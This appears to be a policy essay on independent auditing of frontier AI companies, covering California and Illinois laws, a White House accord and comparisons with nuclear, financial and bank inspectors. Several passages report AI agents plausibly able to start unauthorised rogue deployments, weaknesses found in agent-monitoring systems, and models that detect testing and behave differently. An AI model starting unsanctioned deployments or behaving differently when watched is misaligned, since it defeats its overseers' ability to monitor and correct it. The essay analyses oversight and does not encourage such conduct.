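California passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for outside AI auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, argued that the industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

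The first law, SB 813, creates a government credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks, called independent verification organisations. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a state commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed the removal of both provisions in August. It still opposed both bills because California would be setting its own rules before national and international standards were finished, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

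BSA's objection has some merit, because Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but evaluators are still working out those standards for frontier AI. California's approach of certifying auditors before requiring audits could help fill this gap. Companies also have a mild incentive to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider the fact that the company had an audit under an approved standard, although the audit does not settle the case.

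The second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state and, starting 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits. It applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They may not assign an audit to anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject being audited. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, and they must keep their records for at least ten years.

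Some private evaluators may need to register even if they don't think of themselves as auditors. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow a published safety framework. An embedded evaluator who checks whether a company in San Francisco follows its framework may be doing this kind of audit. If so, an evaluator who had just left the company's safety team could not work on the same subject there for a year. Evaluators who sign long agreements now should leave room to change them before 2029.

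Governor Gavin Newsom moved some of the deadlines forward in an executive order on 18 September, so the criteria for the state credential are now due by 1 May 2027 and registration should open that year. He also requested expert advice by 16 November 2026 on whether verifiers could work on site at frontier companies. The order does not give verifiers a right to enter, though a law based on that idea could.

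California does require independent audits in one narrower field, companion chatbots. Under SB 1119, companies that run them must have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The legislature was evidently willing to require companies to hire auditors where it saw a specific danger to children.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold as the Illinois law and gives companies the same 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in New York, Illinois and California as versions of one template. But Illinois also requires companies to hire an auditor, a duty that the law firm Latham & Watkins says has "no analog in California or New York law". The RAISE Act requires companies to report incidents to New York's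 regulators, but not to let outside evaluators investigate them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

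Each company promised four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. In the quoted wording, the companies promise to work "with" an evaluator but do not commit to making any particular record, model or member of staff available.

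Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. The accord also sets no standards for the auditor's independence, and it lets the company choose the auditor, set the scope of the audit and keep the report private.

The signatories agreed on dates in early December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the White House's list.

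| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The company may also hire the auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check, so the first audit could end up reviewing only plans. An auditor who signs in December should ask for the right to renegotiate the audit's scope once those standards exist.

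A company may be able to meet the December deadline with existing agreements. OpenAI has linked its November pilots to the accord, and one of them gives Transluce six weeks of access to a few models. That might well count as working with an external evaluator, because the accord does not set a minimum.

The accord does give evaluators some bargaining power. A company that has publicly promised an independent audit would find it embarrassing to explain why a respected evaluator had withdrawn. Evaluators can also report to the board committee, which is above the managers whose work is under review, and a contract could guarantee them direct contact with it.

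The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The National Law Review sees merit in this, because a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests should stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. But making the accord's wording compulsory would only require companies to hire evaluators. To give evaluators a right of access, Congress would also have to specify what they can see, who appoints them and what happens to a company that refuses.

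### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. A company that disliked their findings could legally decline the next request.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI leads the evaluations of the models' capabilities and security.

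On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, but the final order cut this to 30. Thirty days is still several times as long as the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the 30 days are a maximum, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post about the framework that put the order into practice in August. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release, so a company that submitted one two days before release would also be taking part.

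Goryachev adds that the framework has confidentiality rules and a classified threshold for which models it covers. If so, the public can't tell whether a company that skipped the tests was supposed to take them. There may be good security reasons to hide which hacking abilities worry the government, but they don't justify keeping the access terms secret too.

By 9 September the administration had still not published the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to release it. The secrecy also hurts private evaluators. If a company has agreed to give government testers a version of its model without safeguards, a nonprofit could cite that agreement when asking for the same access, but only if it can learn the terms.

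## Which nuclear mechanisms a private evaluator can copy

A private evaluator can copy most of the routine work of nuclear inspectors. The differences appear when the inspected party refuses to cooperate, so a fair test of each nuclear mechanism is to ask what happens after a refusal and whether a contract could produce the same result.

Contracts often fail this test because American courts usually award money for the loss a breach causes, and rarely order two organisations to keep working closely together. An evaluator's loss may be tiny. If a company locks out Harrow, the invented nonprofit, for ten days, and Harrow's four staff cost $800 a day each, the obvious loss is $32,000 in wasted wages. At the prices assumed earlier, a one-day shutdown costs a large reactor 30 times as much. Harrow could ask for a clause that charges the company $10 million for each refusal, but courts generally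 won't enforce a sum meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss.

A contract works better where Harrow can respond to a refusal without going to court. If Harrow already holds its evidence and has a clear right to publish, the company would need a court order to stop publication.

| Mechanism | If a nuclear host refuses | If an AI company refuses | What a private evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
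| Managed access | The IAEA can report that it could not verify the host's claim | The evaluator can publish the same conclusion | A contract |
| Publication by default | The NRC publishes anyway | The evaluator publishes anyway | A contract |
| Private interviews | The NRC can penalise the plant | The evaluator reports whom it could not see alone | A contract, plus job protection for sensitive subjects |
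| Entry at short notice | The NRC can fine the plant or shut it | The evaluator can claim its small losses | Legal backing |
| Truthful information | The NRC can impose fines, and liars can face prosecution | The evaluator can correct its report and perhaps sue | Legal backing |
| Escalation | The IAEA's Board can go to the UN Security Council | The company's own board decides | Legal backing |
| Job protection for staff | The Department of Labor can order reinstatement | The employee may win money | Legal backing |
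| Immunity | The inspector can have the case thrown out | The company can waive only its own claims | Not copyable |
| Standing that the host cannot withdraw | The NRC keeps its inspector at the plant | Access ends with the agreement | Not copyable |

### What a contract can copy

Under managed access, a host damages its own case if it hides so much that inspectors can't answer their question, and so does a company. Suppose Harrow wants to verify a company's claim that monitoring software records every action its AI agents take, but the company wants to hide how the agents work. The company could replace the names of its internal tools with numbers and still let Harrow count the actions in both sets of records. If it also withheld the counts, Harrow would report that it could not verify the claim. The contract should state the question in advance, so that the company can't later insist that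 Harrow saw everything it needed.

The penalty is milder than the one a country faces, because no board of governments meets to discuss Harrow's report. But it takes effect without a lawsuit, and a company that invited Harrow in to reassure people will want to avoid it.

Whether a report is published by default depends on who has to act when the two sides disagree. If the contract requires the company's approval, the company can keep the report secret by not answering, and Harrow would have to sue to release it. The company has to act first and defend its reasons if the contract lets Harrow publish on a fixed date unless the company invokes a listed ground. Judges enforce confidentiality agreements, so a vague ground such as "business sensitivity" would remove most of this advantage.

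Harrow can copy private interviews only in part. A contract can give it an hour in a room with an engineer and no manager present. If the company insists on an observer, Harrow can decline the interview and tell readers why. But a contract can't guarantee that the engineer will feel safe enough to speak. An engineer explaining how a system works probably needs only privacy, but one accusing a manager of hiding a fault also needs to know who would reinstate them if they were fired.

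### What needs legal backing

An embedded evaluator with a badge and a company laptop can work on most days without giving notice, while IAEA inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice. A contract can therefore improve on the nuclear rule, but only while the company allows access. The company can revoke that access almost immediately, and it has the most reason to do so just after the evaluator has found a problem.

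Harrow can limit the damage by securing evidence before any dispute, much as the IAEA does with cameras and seals. For example, the company could send an encrypted copy of its monitoring logs to an independent custodian every night, and the contract could let Harrow open the copies if the company cut off its access. Harrow could then review what happened before the cutoff but not what happened afterward, so entry belongs with the mechanisms that need a penalty from outside the contract.

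A contract can also copy part of the duty of truthful information, by requiring complete and accurate answers and making the company correct false ones. But a plant manager who lies to the NRC can go to prison, while under a contract only the company is liable, for damages that Harrow would struggle to prove. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already provides some backing. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The ban is not limited to public statements, so a lie to an evaluator may violate it, but only the state's attorney general could seek the penalty.

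A contract can let an evaluator report a finding as high as the company's board. This helps when managers are hiding a problem from the directors, but not when the directors know about it and side with the managers. Nuclear inspectors' findings, by contrast, can reach bodies that the host does not control. Harrow can reserve the right to warn a public authority, but the authority can act only if there is a law for it to enforce.

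Job protection comes closer to passing the test but still fails. The company can promise not to punish staff who help Harrow, and can let those employees enforce the promise. A court might then award a dismissed engineer money, but would rarely make the company take the engineer back. The government can order a nuclear employer to reinstate a worker. Colleagues deciding whether to speak are likely to care more about keeping their jobs than about a possible settlement two years later.

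### What a private evaluator cannot copy

A company can promise not to sue Harrow and can pay Harrow's legal costs if somebody else does, but it cannot stop a customer, a rival or a prosecutor from bringing a case. IAEA inspectors have immunity because governments agreed to limit their own courts, and the IAEA can waive the immunity of an inspector who abuses it. A nonprofit with four staff has no such agreement with any government, and nobody to supervise how it would use immunity.

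American law offers a small substitute. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A Harrow researcher could share with a prosecutor any logs that pointed to a crime. The Act would not protect the researcher if they posted the logs online, or if the logs showed something dangerous but legal. It also may not defeat a claim for breach of contract, so Harrow should write the same exception into its agreement.

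Harrow also can't copy standing that the company can't withdraw, because every contract ends. The experts whom the European Commission can appoint under the AI Act come close to this, but only because they act for the Commission, which chooses them and decides what to do with their findings. An evaluator who accepts such an appointment gains access but gives up much of the freedom to publish.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

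The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that inspects American nuclear plants but has no power to enter one against its owner's wishes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies founded INPO two months later. They did so partly out of self-interest, since an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all.

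In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing the report. Ten working days on site for a team of 20 comes to about 200 person-days per visit, compared with the 18 person-days that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

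INPO grades each site from one (best) to five. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site gets a four has to explain it at the meeting. A five triggers a shutdown, though no site had received a five since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the sites with the top grade.

INPO can't punish a company that refuses an inspection, but the company's insurer can. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums to plants with better INPO ratings, which it can read at INPO's office but not copy. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight, and its board would quickly discuss dropping a company that left INPO.

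INPO made its reputation at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly, so INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's expertise and persistence mattered a great deal, but it had been complaining for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant.

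In return for this candour, INPO accepts far more secrecy than AI evaluators would want. It shows a plant's assessment only to the company's chief executive and the site's managers. It shares useful lessons with the industry after removing the plant's name, and tells the NRC if it finds serious problems.

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to request some of INPO's other reports, which analyse accidents and faults across the industry. INPO had been giving these reports to the NRC since 1982 on condition that nobody passed them on without its consent. INPO said that it would stop volunteering the reports if the public could read them, although the NRC conceded that it had the power to demand them. This account comes from Edwards (1991), an appeals court opinion that the full court later overturned.

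The full court sided with the NRC. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court ruled that an agency can withhold commercial information that someone provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. The Justice Department noted that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following March. An evaluator should not assume that a report will become public just because a company has volunteered it to an American agency, so the contract has to include the right to publish.

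INPO appears to have helped. The oil spill commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer over 30 years and that the industry's rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. But the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. Its evaluations did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

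Peer inspection would have weaker support in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear companies run similar machines and can lend each other inspectors without revealing much. Having an OpenAI engineer inspect Anthropic would invite a trade-secret dispute. Insurers also have less leverage over AI companies than over nuclear companies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when governments buy AI systems. This could eventually give insurers a reason to demand inspections.

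Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, but only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another said it was too early to commit. Young companies have not yet seen the benefits of membership, and some see it as red tape. A voluntary AI inspectorate might likewise attract the established companies and miss a reckless newcomer.

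### Financial auditors

Company auditors show how a legal requirement can give private inspectors leverage. They work for private firms, and the companies they audit pay them. However, American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so an auditor who withdraws can leave the company unable to meet its obligations to investors. If Harrow withdrew from an AI company, the company could usually still release its next model on schedule.

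After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 303 and the rules under it bar a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor to make the accounts materially misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the rules, its examples of improper pressure included threatening to cancel the audit if the auditor objects to the company's accounting, and trying to get a particular partner removed from the work for the same reason. AI evaluators fear these same forms of pressure, and no comparable American rule protects them.

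Only the SEC can bring civil cases under section 303, so auditors can't sue under it. Enforcement by a regulator may suit a small evaluator better than a right to sue, since the evaluator would not have to pay for the lawsuit.

A listed company that changes auditors must also file a public notice with the SEC within four business days. The notice must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any important disagreements during the previous two financial years and since. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the notice is accurate, and should file the letter within ten business days. A company can still dismiss a difficult auditor, but investors will know about it and can read both accounts.

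Harrow can copy the notice by contract. The company would promise to announce the end of the work within four business days and give its reasons, and Harrow would have the right to reply. This is one of the easiest protections to set up, because Harrow can publish its own account even if the company breaks its promise. The ban on misleading the evaluator is harder to copy, because only the law can create the threat of an SEC case.

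Under a separate escalation rule, auditors may have to report formally to the board if they find illegal conduct that materially affects the accounts and senior managers and the board fail to take appropriate action. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditors must send the SEC their report by the end of the next business day. A law on AI evaluators could use the same sequence for serious dangers, with an AI regulator in place of the SEC. This would give directors a chance to act but would not let them hide the finding from the regulator.

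Auditors need supervision too, as Enron's auditor showed. Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit under the SEC, has inspected audit firms and disciplined bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms, so a company can't shop around for a more favourable auditor.

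### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, it repeated Amodei's comparison with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet: the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. None of them covers what happens if the company refuses.

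Private evaluators lack the legal powers that bank examiners have when someone refuses to cooperate. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison. METR can also question an Anthropic engineer, but the engineer commits no crime by declining to answer.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell doubted that six people could audit a frontier company. He argued that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A company could admit more evaluators, but it could not as easily give them legal power.

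METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner. Examiners' findings are normally secret, and a bank may not publish its own examination report without permission. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors could not see them. If METR had unresolved complaints about Anthropic, it could publish them.

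Anthropic's comparison therefore fairly describes how embedded evaluators work, with desks inside the company and a continuing view of its risks, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that METR can compel Anthropic to act.

### One dispute under four sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator discovers that monitoring stopped for twelve days, although official records show it running throughout. The host demands that the evaluator remove this finding from the report. For the IAEA, the monitoring is a camera over a store of enriched uranium; for the NRC, a radiation alarm at a power plant; and for METR and Apollo Research, the software that monitors a company's AI agents.

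| Day | IAEA | NRC | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspector reports the gap to headquarters | The inspector tells the plant's operators and NRC managers | METR finds the gap in the logs | Apollo finds the gap, if its agreed scope covers those dates |
| 1 (assumed) | The government demands deletion, but inspectors may not take its instructions | The company demands deletion, but the NRC decides what to report | Anthropic demands deletion, but cannot veto a finding about its practices | OpenAI requests redaction of the dates and log extracts as confidential |
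| 14 (assumed) | The government withdraws its acceptance of the inspector | The company presents its evidence at a closing meeting | METR publishes the finding without one detail of model architecture, and comments on the redaction | The two sides still disagree about what is confidential |
| 45 (assumed) | The IAEA rejects the government's explanation that the power failed | The NRC publishes the finding and gives the company 30 days to contest it | Anthropic publishes a reply | OpenAI declines to attest that the monitoring ran throughout |
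| 120 (assumed) | The Board discusses the gap in private, and diplomats describe the meeting to reporters | The NRC decides on a penalty and publishes it | METR checks whether Anthropic has repaired the software | Apollo publishes its report and explains how the redactions affect its conclusions |

None of these rules lets the host erase the finding entirely, but they differ in who learns of it and how soon. IAEA inspectors are the best protected against editing but have the weakest right to inform the public. METR could publish first. The assumed 14 days are slightly longer than Anthropic took to approve two of METR's reviews earlier in 2026. The NRC can be much slower than the table suggests: its Palisades report came out 164 days after the inspectors finished.

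Apollo's case is the hardest to predict, because it is unclear from its published terms who has the final say when Apollo objects to a redaction. Readers will learn about the twelve days if Apollo does, but if OpenAI does, they may learn only that Apollo could not confirm a claim about monitoring. OpenAI could argue, with some justification, that publishing the dates of an outage would help an attacker. A referee could test that argument by asking whether OpenAI had already repaired the fault.

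If the host also refuses to repair the monitoring, the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The IAEA's Board can demand a correction and refer the matter to the Security Council, which may not act. METR and Apollo can tell the public that the software is still broken, but only while the company lets them check it.

### Does private evaluation give companies credit they have not earned?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk object that private evaluation gives companies credibility without constraining them. A company can advertise that respected outsiders examined its model, and can release the model regardless of what they found. The critics also think that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator before starting a reactor, but an AI company can usually release its model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous,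 even if the evaluators ran out of time.

The critics add that evaluators are too close to the companies and draw money and talented people away from campaigns for binding laws. METR tries to limit the first problem by disclosing conflicts of interest it cannot remove. But METR acknowledges that it uses access and free tokens from the companies for its research and engineering as well as evaluations.

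Two American cases give the critics some support. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the danger of falling house prices. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes how regulators stepped back from controlling coal ash after power companies offered a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed, releasing more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

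INPO's success can weaken public inspection. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify cutting the NRC's own inspections. Similarly, a legislator who hears that METR already works inside Anthropic may see less need for an AI law.

Defenders of private evaluation can point to findings that the companies would be unlikely to advertise. METR reported in May 2026 that AI agents inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which run without permission, but that these would not be very robust. Evaluators have also spent weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

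Such findings can change what a company tells the public. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about AI research. The first assessed Anthropic's original report, and the second took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR listed the differences between the two and expected Anthropic to update the public report accordingly. METR had real influence over the report, but this does not show that it could have delayed a model.

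Laws need people who can carry them out. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the requirement would achieve little if nobody knew how to examine a frontier company. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack on 30 September 2026. A campaign for stricter laws can use such evidence, so evaluation and lobbying don't have to compete.

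The objection is right about a single voluntary evaluation, because the company can ignore the result. But dismissing all such evaluations as publicity would go too far. Whether they are more than that depends largely on whether evaluators tell legislators plainly what evaluators cannot do. METR made its limits clear in 2023, when it corrected people who called its early tests audits.

Harrow can also limit how much credit a company takes for being evaluated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the warning is sound. The contract could forbid the company from calling the evaluation an approval or a certificate, and require any advertisement that mentions Harrow to link to the full report. Harrow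 could state on the report's first page that the company had no duty to act on the findings.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can check for theft by counting the material they protect. An evaluator can't use this method for an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals on the company's computers.

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to countable nuclear material. Chips exist in known numbers and use a lot of electricity, and Illinois uses the number of operations in a training run to decide which companies need an audit. A count can suggest that a company has secretly trained a large model, but it can't show whether the model is dangerous, because two models of the same size can behave very differently. For the same reason, a company and an evaluator can't use a formula like the IAEA's to work out how many days of inspection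 a model needs.

Models also change much faster than reactors. If a company changes its model every week, an evaluator on INPO's two-year schedule would miss about 103 versions between visits. Even during a six-week assessment, the model would change about six times. Desai describes a new commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, but a model updated weekly would still change about 13 times between tests.

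Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture periodically, examining major releases and incidents as they occur, and using automated checks for whatever changes fastest. A contractual right to return after a major change may therefore be worth more than a longer first visit. The contract has to define "major", or the company will decide what counts. The definition could include any new round of training, any new tool that lets the model act on other computers, and any weakening of the safeguards.

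Another difference is that some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which a reactor cannot do. An IAEA inspector has to worry about deception by the host, but an AI evaluator also has to consider that the model may have misled everyone, including an entirely honest company.

AI evaluators have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because an AI incident can be rerun. The IAEA lost sight of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025 and cannot go back to watch where it went. An AI company can save the exact version of a model involved in an incident, along with its instructions and logs, and let an evaluator run the same situation again months later. Because the model's outputs are partly random, it may not repeat what it did, but the evaluator can run the situation a thousand times and see how often it does.
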